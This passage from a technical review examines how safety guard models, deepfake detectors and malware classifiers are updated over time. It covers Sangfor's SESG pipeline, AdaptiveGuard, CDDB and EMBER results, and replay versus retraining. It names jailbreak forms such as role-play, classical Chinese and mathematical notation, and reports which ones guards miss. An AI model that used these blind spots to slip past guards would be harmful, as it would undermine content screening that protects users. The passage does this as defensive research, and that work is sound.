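Yang and colleagues ran one true sequence, in which a single model learned all ten attacks in turn. It caught 100% of the test prompts for every attack, or 98% on average if training on each attack stopped early. They conclude that the model remembers the earlier attacks, but by their description, they tested each attack just after the model had trained on it. These results give only the diagonal of the earlier matrix R, R(j, j), and measuring forgetting also requires the entries below it. They don't report retesting the model on the first attack after it had learned the tenth, or how well it handled ordinary prompts by then.

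The evaluation of AdaptiveGuard also didn't include harmless prompts in unusual forms, such as a programming question or an encoded greeting. The reported results therefore can't show whether it learned to recognise harmful requests inside code or learned to treat code itself as harmful.

### Why updates need harmless prompts in the new form

If every training prompt in a new form is harmful, the form alone predicts the label, which is why Kang and colleagues disguised acceptable comments too. If a small classifier like the one in the four-comment example has a feature that is 1 for every prompt in the new form, the gradient for that feature's weight is again the sum of the errors, p − y, over those prompts. When all of them are harmful, each error is p − 1, which is always negative, so every training step increases the weight.

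Suppose the update includes one harmful and one harmless prompt in the new form, and the classifier gives both a 0.3 probability of being harmful. The terms are −0.7 and +0.3, so the weight still rises at first. It stops rising once the two probabilities add up to 1. To reduce the loss further, the classifier has to use features that differ between the prompts, such as the request each contains.

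Ordinary harmless prompts can't replace harmless prompts written in the same form as the new attacks. The feature that marks this form is 0 for ordinary prompts, so they add nothing to the gradient for its weight. For example, a guard trained only on coded attacks and plain harmless questions can classify every training example correctly by blocking all coded prompts.

Existing guard models seem to have learned some shortcuts of this kind. *NotInject* is a test set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. These are only about 2 and 12 prompts, and some other guard models flagged few or none. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found that a single trigger word raised refusal rates by 40–50%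 in harmless contexts, a much larger effect. Similar words that aren't typical of attacks had no such effect.

*DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training data. Leaving disguised harmless prompts out of a guard model's training data reduced the share of harmless prompts it allowed from 98.8% to 81.5% on one test and from 80.0% to 59.0% on another.

### A guard model updated in production

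*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes SESG, a system that includes harmless examples in every update to a guard model. Sangfor, a Chinese technology company, uses SESG to maintain a commercial guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. The paper covers six updates, from v0 to v6, made between April and June 2026.

Two kinds of failure trigger an update. One is a new form, such as a harmful request in classical Chinese, as role-play or in mathematical notation. Sangfor's security team collects these from customers, its own tests, research papers and online forums. The other is new content in ordinary language, such as misinformation that could cause physical harm. Customers report most of these gaps, but SESG also looks for them automatically by measuring how far a conversation x is from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data:

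s(x) = (1/10) · Σ (1 − cos(φ(x), φ(x′)))

Here φ gives a text's embedding, and the sum runs over the ten neighbours x′. SESG groups conversations with unusually high scores and sends any group of at least 30 to the security team, which decides whether the group represents a new harm. An update starts only after the team confirms that it does.

Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new form, SESG applies the same rewriting rules to harmful and harmless requests, so the form does not predict the label. Most of these harmless requests are ordinary, but 20–30% are deliberately close to the boundary with harmful ones.

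For new content, every acceptable example is about the same topic as the harmful ones, so a guard can't tell them apart by topic alone. One harmful example recommends switching on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which could ignite the gas. Its acceptable counterpart says to open the windows and leave.

### Rebalancing towards the guard's own errors

SESG next runs the current guard on each new example eight times. An example counts as hard if the guard gets it wrong in any run or if its average confidence is 0.8 or less. SESG keeps all the hard examples and adds some easy ones. For the label that the guard handles better, it adds half as many easy examples as there are hard ones, and for the other label, a quarter as many.

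In one comparison, this reduced a batch of 4,000 examples about gambling to 2,740. The published totals imply roughly 1,520 hard harmful examples and 560 hard acceptable ones. Adding 25% to the first and 50% to the second gives the 1,900 harmful and 840 acceptable examples in the reduced batch. That batch still leans heavily towards harmful examples, which the old guard often missed.

| Threat and training data | Examples | Recall | False-positive rate |
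|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling: before any update | – | 42.58% | 17.79% |
| Gambling: all new examples | 4,000 | 96.92% | 2.01% |
| Gambling: hard examples only | 2,080 | 89.92% | 8.77% |
| Gambling: rebalanced | 2,740 | 98.88% | 1.50% |
| Role-play: before any update | – | 97.38% | 66.87% |
| Role-play: all new examples | 4,000 | 97.62% | 1.40% |
| Role-play: hard examples only | 1,674 | 89.37% | 3.11% |
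| Role-play: rebalanced | 2,235 | 97.70% | 1.71% |

Before the updates, the guard missed most harmful gambling content but blocked two thirds of harmless role-play prompts. Its F1 score on role-play was still 84%, which barely reflects how unusable the guard would have been for anyone who wanted help with a play.

Rebalancing did slightly better than the full batch on gambling and about equally well on role-play, so its main advantage is that it needs less data. Training on the hard examples alone was clearly worse. Ming and colleagues don't report a version without harmless examples in the new form, so it's unclear how much of the improvement comes from including them. But role-play illustrates why such examples are needed, since the old guard seems to have treated the form itself as a sign of harm.

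### Retention over six rounds

The next table gives F1 scores for every version. The last column is the average over six public benchmarks of general safety screening.

| Version | Classical Chinese | Territorial misinformation | Physical-harm misinformation | Gambling | Role-play | Mathematical notation | General screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v0 | 72.7 | 21.6 | 61.0 | 52.4 | 84.1 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
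| v1 | 96.7 | 24.6 | 71.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 57.4 | 85.8 |
| v2 | 96.1 | 99.0 | 70.0 | 55.5 | 84.8 | 62.9 | 85.2 |
| v3 | 95.6 | 98.9 | 99.2 | 60.0 | 87.1 | 64.7 | 86.2 |
| v4 | 95.2 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 98.6 | 87.3 | 66.6 | 86.4 |
| v5 | 96.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.4 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| v6 | 96.2 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 86.8 |

The columns list the threats in the order they arrived. Each score jumps in the round when the guard was trained on that threat and then stays high. Forgetting, as measured by Chaudhry and colleagues' metric, averages only 0.5 points over the first five threats. Learning earlier threats sometimes helped a little with later ones, but the guard still needed a separate update for each.

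General screening improved slightly on average, although the score on one benchmark, OpenAI's moderation test set, fell from 77.8 to 73.8 in the fourth round before recovering to 77.0 in the fifth. Ming and colleagues also repeated the six rounds with three other base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. The final versions scored above 95 on all six threats, and general screening stayed roughly stable.

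These results show that one small model can handle all six threats, but not that it can learn them one after another without forgetting. In each round, SESG trains a fresh copy of the base model on all the data it has kept so far, which is joint training on a growing dataset. Ming and colleagues don't report what happens if the deployed model trains on each new batch alone, so there is no lower baseline for comparison.

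Retraining caused small losses even when it included all the old data. In the fifth round, scores on the four earlier threats fell by 1.5 to 2 points. A corrective stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct labels and penalises missed harm more than false alarms, brought them back up. SESG uses this stage when the score on the new threat is between 90 and 95 or the score on an earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points. If the score on the new threat is below 90, SESG generates new data, and after a second failure it hands the threat to a person.

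### AdaptiveGuard on threats with new content

Ming and colleagues also tested AdaptiveGuard on the same six threats. Its detector never reacted to the territorial or physical-harm misinformation, so it didn't update, and its F1 scores on them were 18.8 and 70.1. This is as expected for a detector designed to find unusual forms, since a false claim about which country a city belongs to can look like any other sentence.

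On the other four threats, the detector flagged only 20–60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues still gave AdaptiveGuard all of SESG's generated examples, and it scored between 86.4 and 94.5. SESG scored between 96.7 and 98.6 on these threats in the rounds that introduced them. AdaptiveGuard's light updates therefore worked fairly well with good training data, and its failure to detect new content was the more serious weakness.

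### The operator's own evaluation

Sangfor staff co-wrote the paper, and the company built the main test sets from its own traffic. The paper describes these sets as containing harmful prompts that the guard had allowed and harmless ones that it had flagged. Selecting errors would lower the older versions' scores, much as the filter in DynEscape did for existing detectors. But the description can't be literally true of v0 for role-play, since v0 already caught 97% of the harmful role-play prompts.

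The comparison with other companies' guards is also not entirely fair. Sangfor's categories follow the legal requirements of the country where it operates, and a guard built for another policy need not flag a wrong claim about territory. One of Google's ShieldGemma models scored 0 on that threat, but this is weak evidence of how well it detects what it was designed to detect.

As a check on their own data, Ming and colleagues built three further test sets from published attacks, on which the final version of the guard had F1 scores of 94.0, 97.1 and 92.4. These sets contain only harmful prompts, so precision is automatically 100% and recall equals F1/(2 − F1). Recall was therefore about 89%, 94% and 86%, which means the guard missed between 6% and 14% of the attacks. Without harmless prompts, the sets also can't show whether the guard flags prompts for their form alone.

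The company's own test sets contain harmless prompts in the new forms, and the scores there are high enough to rule out severe over-blocking. Even if all of v6's errors were false alarms, its false-positive rate would be at most about 9% on any of the six threats. v6 may still over-block more generally. On XSTest, a public benchmark with harmless prompts that look dangerous, it had an F1 score of 82.7, while the best openly available guard in the comparison scored 92.6.

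Over the same months, Sangfor needed to add 15 threats in total, and SESG handled 14 of them without a human takeover. A human had to take over for an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples were weak in that language. The paper gives detailed results for only six of the 15, which Ming and colleagues chose as representative.

An update took 16 hours, or 24 with the corrective stage, and about two of those hours were human work. The manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The figures don't include the time it takes to notice a threat and collect the 30 or more examples an update requires, during which the guard remains exposed.

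## What do deepfake and malware detectors show about longer sequences?

Sangfor updated its guard model six times, and DynEscape has nine disguises. Researchers have trained deepfake detectors on up to twelve sources of fake images, one after another, and malware detectors on a year of new software, month by month. These detectors also sort inputs into two classes, so their results give some idea of what might happen to a text classifier after more updates.

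### The Continual Deepfake Detection Benchmark

Li, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *A Continual Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, combined published image collections into a benchmark known as CDDB. Each domain pairs fake images from one source with real images. It has three sequences:

- easy, with seven domains: GauGAN, BigGAN, CycleGAN, IMLE, FaceForensics++, CRN and WildDeepfake
- hard, with five: GauGAN, BigGAN, WildDeepfake, WhichFaceReal and SAN
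- long, with twelve: the seven easy domains, then Glow, StarGAN, StyleGAN, WhichFaceReal and SAN

Most of these pair a known generator's fakes with real images from its training data. BigGAN's fakes, for example, appear with ImageNet photographs, so a detector can't easily tell real from fake by subject. WildDeepfake and WhichFaceReal contain fakes from unknown generators, collected from the internet.

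A deepfake detector's final output is always "real" or "fake", but it may learn finer labels during training, such as "GauGAN fake". Li and colleagues found that training on finer labels changes which methods work. LUCIR, a replay method designed for class-incremental learning, normally adjusts its last layer to avoid favouring the newest classes. It scored 87.24% on the easy sequence with this adjustment and 91.21% without it. A detector that mistakes an old fake for one from the newest generator still correctly outputs "fake", so the bias that LUCIR corrects does little harm here.

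Li and colleagues report average accuracy, forgetting, average precision (a summary of precision at all levels of recall) and accuracy at naming the source. None of these is recall at a fixed false-positive rate. Their forgetting score for domain i is the average change over all later rounds, which in the earlier notation is

1/(n − i) · Σⱼ₌ᵢ₊₁…ₙ [R(j, i) − R(i, i)],

where n is the number of domains. The printed formula divides by n − i − 1 instead, which is zero for the second-to-last domain, so this is presumably a slip. Later papers don't necessarily use the same measure. Wang and colleagues report forgetting of 0.69 points for S-Prompts on the hard sequence, which matches the drop between each domain's first and final scores. Averaging over all later rounds would give only 0.27.

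Sequential fine-tuning did worse than no updates. A detector trained only on ProGAN, a generator outside the three sequences, averaged 66.68% on the easy sequence. After fine-tuning on the seven domains in turn, it averaged 60.28%. It scored 78.77% on WildDeepfake, the last domain, but below 58% on five of the six earlier ones.

### Whether longer sequences cause more forgetting

The next table gives each method's best average accuracy in Li and colleagues' main comparison, with a memory of 1,500 images. iCaRL and LUCIR combine stored images with distillation, and LRCIL stores intermediate features. DyTox also stores images, but it is a transformer with about three times as many parameters as the convolutional network that the other methods use.

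| Method | Easy, 7 domains | Hard, 5 domains | Long, 12 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCIL | 89.33% | 77.28% | 88.49% |
| iCaRL | 90.43% | 81.28% | 89.05% |
| LUCIR | 92.00% | 83.42% | 88.57% |
| DyTox | 96.54% | 88.84% | 94.04% |
| Joint training, convolutional network | 95.20% | 85.29% | 93.17% |
| Joint training, transformer | 95.53% | 87.93% | 95.31% |

The shortest sequence has the lowest scores, even with joint training, so scores here depend more on which domains a sequence contains than on how many.

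Accuracy is lower on the long sequence of twelve domains than on the easy sequence of seven, but joint training is also less accurate on the long one, so the gap between each method and joint training is a better measure of the effect of length. From the easy sequence to the long one, this gap shrinks from 5.9 to 4.7 points for LRCIL and from 4.8 to 4.1 for iCaRL. It grows from 3.2 to 4.6 for LUCIR, and DyTox goes from 1.0 point above joint training to 1.3 below. These results are reassuring, given that each domain's share of the fixed 1,500-image memory fell from about 214 images to 125.

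However, the twelve domains may not all pose different problems. IMLE and CRN both imitate scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto*, and the detector trained only on ProGAN scored 60.93% on both. Training on CRN in the sixth round probably refreshes what the detector learned about IMLE in the fourth. Li and colleagues also tested only one order of each sequence. Their main comparison on the hard and long sequences omits sequential fine-tuning, which they tested on the hard sequence only with corrupted images and unseen generators. It's therefore unclear how much forgetting the other methods prevented on ordinary test images.

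DyTox's lead over joint training on the easy sequence comes almost entirely from WildDeepfake, where DyTox scored 86.82% and joint training scored 80.22%. WildDeepfake is the last domain, so DyTox had just trained on it for a whole round. Joint training was better on GauGAN and BigGAN, the first two domains.

### How many old images a deepfake detector needs

Reducing the memory hurts some methods much more than others. These are average accuracies on the hard sequence, with the same training objective for all three methods wherever some images are stored:

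| Stored images | iCaRL | LUCIR | DyTox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 81.16% | 83.42% | 88.60% |
| 1,000 | 79.76% | 82.53% | 87.39% |
| 500 | 73.98% | 79.70% | 87.64% |
| 100 | – | – | 86.38% |
| 0 | – | – | 51.27% |

DyTox scores only about two points lower with 100 stored images, or 20 per domain, than with 1,500. With no stored images, its score is close to chance, according to Wang and colleagues, who ran that test themselves. Privacy rules that let an operator keep even a few old examples could therefore make a big difference.

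DyTox depends just as much on pretraining. Li and colleagues started it from a network already trained to recognise ordinary objects. When they instead trained it from scratch with 500 stored images, it reached only about 56%.

### S-Prompts and later work

S-Prompts stores no images and keeps a separate prompt for each domain. Wang and colleagues compared it on the hard sequence with other methods that store none:

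| Method without stored images | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 50.59% | 42.62 |
| LwF | 60.94% | 13.53 |
| L2P, which shares prompts between domains | 61.28% | 9.23 |
| S-Prompts, image model only | 74.51% | 1.30 |
| S-Prompts with CLIP | 88.65% | 0.69 |

Separate prompts clearly help, but the 14-point difference between the two versions of S-Prompts seems to come from CLIP's better features for telling real images from fakes. CLIP was trained on a huge number of captioned images, and joint training also does better with it, at 91.91% against 85.50%. Domain identification doesn't explain the difference, because the image-only version identified the domain slightly more often, 82% of the time against 80%.

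The 88.65% dates from 2022 and is best read as a historical reference point. In 2026, *Inherited Adapter Experts*, discussed earlier, reported gains over prompts alone on some of the same domains. *LoRAX* (2025) uses CDDB for a different task, testing whether a model can name the generator of an image, and accepts any "real" class for a real image. Its scores aren't comparable with real-or-fake accuracy, because a model that recognises a fake but names the wrong generator is marked wrong.

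*Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) studies learning in chronological order, *AIFIND* (2026) covers forged faces, and *Preserving Knowledge across Space and Time for Continual Video Deepfake Detection* (2026) covers deepfake videos.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that relies on a steady supply of new training data. Participants in an open competition generate images and video meant to fool the current detectors, and the published collection includes 50,399 images from 78 participants. The paper tests one fixed version of the detector on 19 public datasets without adapting it to any of them. The test is broad, but measuring forgetting would require comparing this version with at least one earlier one.

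### Generators that the detector has never seen

An operator also needs to know how a detector handles the next generator before there is training data for it. In the master's thesis *On Domain-Incremental Learning methods and its applications to forgery detection*, Nicolas (2023) trained detectors on the hard sequence and then tested them on Glow, StarGAN and CycleGAN.

| Method without stored images | Five known domains | Three unseen generators |
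|---|---|---|
| LwF | 60.94% | 50.05% |
| DyTox | 51.27% | 50.46% |
| L2P | 61.28% | 57.34% |
| S-Prompts | 88.65% | 76.79% |
| MoP-CLIP | 88.54% | 82.02% |

The first two methods do no better than guessing on unseen generators, but sharing weights between domains does not necessarily prevent generalisation. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, with IMLE, CRN and Glow as the unseen generators, LRCIL, iCaRL and LUCIR averaged between 78% and 79%. All three share weights but use stored examples.

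Their test also shows that comparing accuracy alone can miss a large loss in a detector's ability to rank fakes above real images. The detector trained only on ProGAN was 50.95% accurate on the three unseen generators, and sequential fine-tuning on the hard sequence gave 50.23%. Average precision, however, was 81.61% before fine-tuning and 52.19% after. The original detector still ranked most fakes above most real images and mainly needed a different threshold, but fine-tuning destroyed its ability to rank them.

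MoP-CLIP mixes the prompts of several domains when an image looks unfamiliar. Nicolas also tested a version that always mixes them and one that always chooses a single prompt:

| Version | Known domains | Unseen generators |
|---|---|---|
| Always one prompt | 89.48% | 76.95% |
| Always a mixture | 72.51% | 89.21% |
| MoP-CLIP | 88.54% | 82.02% |

These figures give a rough estimate of how often MoP-CLIP detects unfamiliar images. If each version was equally accurate on the images MoP-CLIP classified as familiar and on the rest, then MoP-CLIP classified about 59% of the images from unseen generators as familiar. The same calculation for known domains implies that it classified 5.5% of images as unfamiliar, close to the 6% that its threshold should produce, so the estimate is at least plausible. On this estimate, MoP-CLIP handled most new fakes as old ones, much as a text guard model might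 assign a new kind of jailbreak to an old category and apply the wrong rules.

### Forgetting that comes and goes

Nicolas also built a longer sequence, iCasia, in which the detector has to separate untouched photographs from ones that people have edited, for example by pasting in part of another picture. The first of its twelve domains has no added corruption, and each of the other eleven applies one kind, such as blur or a change in contrast.

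When Nicolas fine-tuned the forgery detector MVSS-Net on these domains in turn, its F1 score on clean photographs rose and fell repeatedly. It was about 0.50 after the round on contrast and about 0.95 after the round on JPEG compression. Nicolas suggests that some corruptions are too different from the clean images, while others work like extra clean training data. Measured forgetting therefore depends heavily on which domain comes last, and a developer who tested only after the JPEG round could conclude there was no problem.

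S-Prompts and MoP-CLIP averaged 83.05% and 86.38% on the domains seen so far, while a specialised forgery detector trained with EWC, LwF or a similar penalty reached 67.45% to 71.39%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the continual-learning methods, because the underlying networks also differ. But Nicolas ran every method with its default settings, which is realistic for an operator who doesn't know what the next domain will be.

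### Malware, one month at a time

Antivirus companies face the same problem on a much larger scale. *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (Rahman, Wright and Coull, 2022) cites a count of more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Retraining on every sample is expensive, but deleting old samples might let attackers reuse old malware instead of writing new programs.

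They tested eleven methods. Their main dataset, EMBER, describes Windows programs with 2,381 features, such as the functions a program imports. For domain-incremental learning, they used harmless and malicious programs from 2018 and treated each of the twelve months as a domain. In the other two settings, the detector had to name the malware family, a group of programs that share much of their code. The 100 EMBER families arrived five at a time, except that the class-incremental setting started with 50.

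The table shows accuracy on EMBER, averaged over the steps of each sequence. The last column is the gap to joint training in the domain-incremental setting.

| Methods | Task-incremental | Class-incremental | Domain-incremental | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 75.7% | 26.6% | 93.1% | 2.8 |
| Penalties on weight changes (EWC and two relatives) | 73.6–85.9% | 8.4–27.3% | 92.8–93.1% | 2.8–3.1 |
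| LwF and generated replay | 77.7–93.9% | 11.9–27.0% | 93.1–93.4% | 2.5–2.8 |
| Experience replay and A-GEM, with stored programs | 90.4–94.0% | 28.0% | 75.9–77.5% | 18.4–20.0 |
| iCaRL | – | 62.8% | – | – |
| Joint training | 97.1% | 87.7% | 95.9% | 0 |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that continual learning sometimes reduced accuracy by more than 70 points compared with joint training, but those losses occurred in the class-incremental setting. In the domain-incremental setting, even sequential fine-tuning never fell below 91.3%, so there was no catastrophic forgetting for the other methods to prevent. The penalties and generated replay all finished within 0.6 points of each other. Each result is an average of ten runs, but with standard deviations of up to 1 point, such small differences are weak evidence that any one method is better.

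The 2.8-point gap still matters in practice. Joint training reduces the error rate from 6.9% to 4.1%. For a service that receives a million programs a day, as VirusTotal does, this would mean about 28,000 fewer errors a day if the test results carried over. But forgetting may not explain the whole gap. By December, joint training uses twelve months of data, and more data would help even if the programs hadn't changed. A table of accuracy on each month's programs after each update would help separate the two effects.

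The risk of long sequences is clearer in class-incremental learning. Rahman and colleagues tested iCaRL on 18 families of Android malware from the Drebin dataset, where it scored 96.2%, less than 3 points below joint training. On EMBER's 100 families, it scored 25 points below joint training. They think this is partly because iCaRL has a fixed-size memory, so each new family leaves less room for the others, although EMBER is also a harder dataset.

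### Which old programs to replay

Experience replay and A-GEM did much worse than sequential fine-tuning in the monthly test. Replaying old programs isn't harmful in itself, however. In a second experiment, Rahman and colleagues simply added a random share of all earlier data to each month's training set:

| Share of old data replayed | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93.0% |
| 1% | 93.9% |
| 5% | 94.5% |
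| 10% | 94.7% |
| 20% | 95.0% |
| 50% | 95.4% |
| 100% | 96.4% |

Replaying even 1% of the old programs beat every continual-learning method in the monthly comparison. Replaying 20% halved the training time, but the company must still store all the old programs, or at least a large sample of them.

Malware detectors keep improving with much larger amounts of stored data than deepfake detectors do. For DyTox on CDDB, storing 100 images (about 0.4% of the hard sequence) closed 96% of the gap between having no memory and joint training. For malware, storing 1% of the old data closed only about a quarter of the equivalent gap, and storing 50% closed about 70%.

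*MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Malware families are so varied that a detector needs many different samples to learn what one looks like. iCaRL stores the examples closest to a class's average, so it captures this variety poorly. MADAR instead replays a diverse set of programs, and the paper reports that this significantly outperforms earlier methods on large Windows and Android datasets.

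*LAMDA* (2025) covers a much longer period, with over a million Android apps dated from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. The apps include harmless software and malware from 1,380 families. *LAMDA* trains detectors on some periods, tests them on others, and tracks how the features of individual families change. These tests mainly measure how detectors age. A developer could also use the dates to update a detector year by year and then retest it on malware from 2013, but the most useful test would be on families that disappeared for years and then returned.

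### Why the two fields get different results

Methods with separate components suit image generators because different generators' images are fairly easy to tell apart. S-Prompts identified the correct one of five domains about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Each domain also has a clear start, and an old generator's images stay the same when a new generator appears.

S-Prompts may not be recognising traces of the generator itself, because it compares general CLIP features, which also describe what a picture shows. It identified WildDeepfake and WhichFaceReal, which contain faces, 97% of the time, but did much worse on GauGAN and BigGAN, which both generate a wide range of scenes and objects. If subject matter explains this difference, a second face generator would be much harder to separate from the first.

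Malware from different months has no such boundaries. The same families appear in many months, and Rahman, Wright and Coull found that some became more or less common during the year. Families also develop gradually. The Zeus banking trojan, for example, has produced 556 versions in 35 families since 2006. A component trained on March would share most of its malware with the one for April, and often there would be no correct choice between them for a given program. Rahman, Wright and Coull also plotted EMBER's features and found that harmful and harmless programs overlap heavily.

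These differences probably explain part of the contrast, but pretraining is another plausible explanation. The best deepfake detectors start from large pretrained networks, and DyTox lost about 30 points without one. The malware detector was a small network trained from scratch on lists of program features. None of these papers tests a malware detector that starts from a large pretrained network, so it's unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the malware itself.

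### Which case text moderation resembles

None of these studies includes text, so the comparison has to rely on the benchmarks described earlier. The answer seems to depend on where the text comes from.

The disguises in DynEscape are more like image generators, because the boundaries between them are sharp and training on one often doesn't help with another. But the similarity is limited. Some disguises do transfer well to others, and SOYO, which chooses between separate components, scored lower than DynDetect, which replays examples through one shared model. Real users can also combine two disguises in one comment, so no single component is the right choice for it.

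Real attack prompts look more like malware. In BrowseSafe++, role manipulation persisted from quarter to quarter while its share changed, much as malware families do. The jailbreak detector that Piet and colleagues left unchanged also got worse over several months.

Separate components might work well for attack prompts with an obvious form, such as classical Chinese or mathematical notation. They would be much less useful for false claims in ordinary language. AdaptiveGuard's detector for unusual inputs never flagged the territorial misinformation in Sangfor's tests, and a component selector that relies on similar features would probably miss such claims too.

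## When is updating step by step better than retraining or rewriting the policy?

Sangfor retrains its guard model on all its data in every round, and joint training also did best in the monthly malware test. An operator with a small classifier and all the old data might therefore conclude that it doesn't need domain-incremental learning.

That conclusion seems right for many safety classifiers. The main exceptions are those whose operators don't have the old data or update so often that full retraining becomes too expensive.

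### GDumb

*GDumb* (Prabhu, Torr and Dokania, 2020) presents an early version of this objection. Its deliberately crude method fills a fixed memory with examples as they arrive, keeping the number per class equal. When someone needs predictions, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples alone.

On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of ten kinds of object, GDumb reached 61.3% accuracy with 1,000 stored images. The best competing method reached 49.3%, even though it was designed for this kind of test. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, GDumb averaged 45.2% when the classes arrived in 20 rounds, while BiC, a method that corrects a bias towards recent classes, averaged 63.8%. GDumb trained only on its 2,000 stored images, about 4% of the training data, while BiC could also train on all of each new round's images. But when the test began with 50 classes and then added one at a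 time, GDumb beat BiC by 11 points.

All of these tests are class- or task-incremental, and GDumb wouldn't work unchanged for a safety classifier. It stores a new example only if its class has less than an equal share of the memory. With two labels and 1,000 places, the memory is full once it holds 500 harmful and 500 acceptable comments, so GDumb would then discard every example of the next disguise. An operator would need to balance the memory by domain as well as by label.

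### Comparisons at equal compute

*Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023) gives every method access to all the old data but limits its training time. The paper argues that this is closer to an operator's real constraints. It estimates that storing one well-known benchmark costs a few cents a month, while training on it continually costs about $100.

The baseline continues training the current model on a random sample of all the stored data, with equal numbers from each class. None of the more elaborate methods consistently beat it. On landmark photographs sorted by upload date, the baseline averaged 35.7% and a leading distillation method averaged 26.4%. On a larger set of object photographs, the gap was only one percentage point.

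The comparison is slightly unfair to distillation, which takes more compute per step because the old model also has to process each example. Prabhu and colleagues gave it two thirds as many training steps as the baseline. They estimate that computing a network's outputs takes half as much compute as computing its gradients. If outputs take 1 unit and gradients take 2, an ordinary step takes 3 units and a distillation step takes 4, so distillation should have had three quarters as many steps as the baseline. The missing steps might explain the one-point gap but probably not the nine-point one.

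The winning baseline is itself a way of updating step by step. It is replay with an unlimited memory, and it never starts again from scratch. A model that spent the whole accumulated budget in one go did better still, but doing that after every update is expensive. If one incremental update costs C and retraining after update t costs t · C, then n rounds of retraining cost

C · (1 + 2 + … + n) = C · n(n + 1)/2.

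Suppose each update adds the same amount of data, and training on that amount takes compute C. Over six updates, retraining on all the data so far each time takes 21C, while training only on the new data takes 6C. A company can easily afford 21C for a small guard model. With weekly updates for a year, the totals rise to 1,378C and 52C.

Later work mostly supports simple replay. *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon et al., 2025) found that when the memory was large, replay outperformed more specialised methods with a fraction of the computation. But a large memory also made it harder for the model to learn new tasks. Suppose a toxicity filter has 100,000 old comments and 2,000 new ones that disguise abuse in a new way. If it samples them all equally, only about 2% of its training examples show the new disguise. The operator can sample the new comments more often, but this increases the risk of forgetting.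 The paper's method instead resets the weights that contribute least to learning and averages the model's weights during training.

For language models, *SuRe* (2025) found that replay works better than the literature often acknowledges, even with randomly chosen examples. *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found fairly small differences between replay and joint training at the same number of training steps. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) makes replay more efficient by replaying fewer old examples while the model learns a new task, then adding a short phase of extra replay.

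None of these studies tested safety classifiers, but they suggest that an operator with plenty of old data should try plain replay before more complicated methods and compare it with full retraining.

### When the old data are missing

Privacy law is the most common reason given for not keeping old data. Under Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, organisations may keep identifiable personal data only as long as they need it for the purpose for which they process it. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances.

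However, it's not clear that these rules favour step-by-step updates. Prabhu and colleagues point out that a trained model retains information about its training examples, and that researchers have reconstructed many of them from the model alone. Deleting a comment may therefore not solve the privacy problem if the updates are designed to preserve what the model learned from it. The European Data Protection Board concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous has to be assessed case by case. An operator can avoid part of the problem by training on generated examples, as Sangfor does.

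When the law bans possessing some material, the ban covers new examples as well as old ones, so an operator who can't store the material for retraining usually can't collect it for an incremental update either. For example, section 2252A of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a federal crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material.

The argument for updating step by step is stronger when the data belong to someone else. *FETCH* (2024) notes that licensing can also make it impossible to save raw data. For example, a customer might let a vendor train on its chatbot logs for a month and then require the vendor to delete them. The vendor can update its guard model during that month and keep only the new weights. It should try to get permission to keep a small test set, because without one it can't tell whether later updates damage performance on that customer's traffic.

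Updating step by step is most clearly better when an operator downloads a guard model without its training data. Joint training is then impossible, so the operator needs a method that uses no old examples. *From Weights to Features* (2026) presents one that, on a language-model benchmark, performed about as well as replaying between 2% and 10% of the old data. That is encouraging, but EWC's very uneven results on toxicity and deepfakes are a reason to test any such method carefully.

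A simpler solution is to leave the downloaded guard unchanged, train a second classifier on the new threat, and block an input if either one flags it. Recall on old threats can't fall, since every input the first guard flagged is still blocked. But each added classifier can add false alarms. If the guard and nine added classifiers each wrongly flag a different 1% of harmless prompts, the system blocks 10%.

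Storage limits are a weaker argument for updating step by step, partly because methods that keep no examples may store other things instead. *LibContinual* (2025) therefore counts all the extra storage a method needs. On CIFAR-10, two methods that each used about 100 MB differed by 9 points in accuracy, so the amount of storage alone is a poor guide to accuracy.

Full retraining can also be fast enough that the need for a quick response is not always a reason to update step by step. Sangfor's updates take no more than a day even with full retraining. If an attack spreads within hours, an operator could release a quick update based on a few examples, as in *Rapid Response*, and replace it with a fully retrained model later.

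### Guard models that read a policy

Retraining and replay are both difficult when the rules change, because the old labels may now be wrong. Some guard models instead take the written policy as input along with the content, so the operator can change a rule by editing the text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models of this kind, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, that reason about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, operators can deploy a changed rule in hours instead of weeks.

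If the forum from the earlier example bans tips on extreme fasting, its moderators can add a sentence to the policy. The weights don't change, so there is no catastrophic forgetting, although the new sentence might still affect verdicts on other posts.

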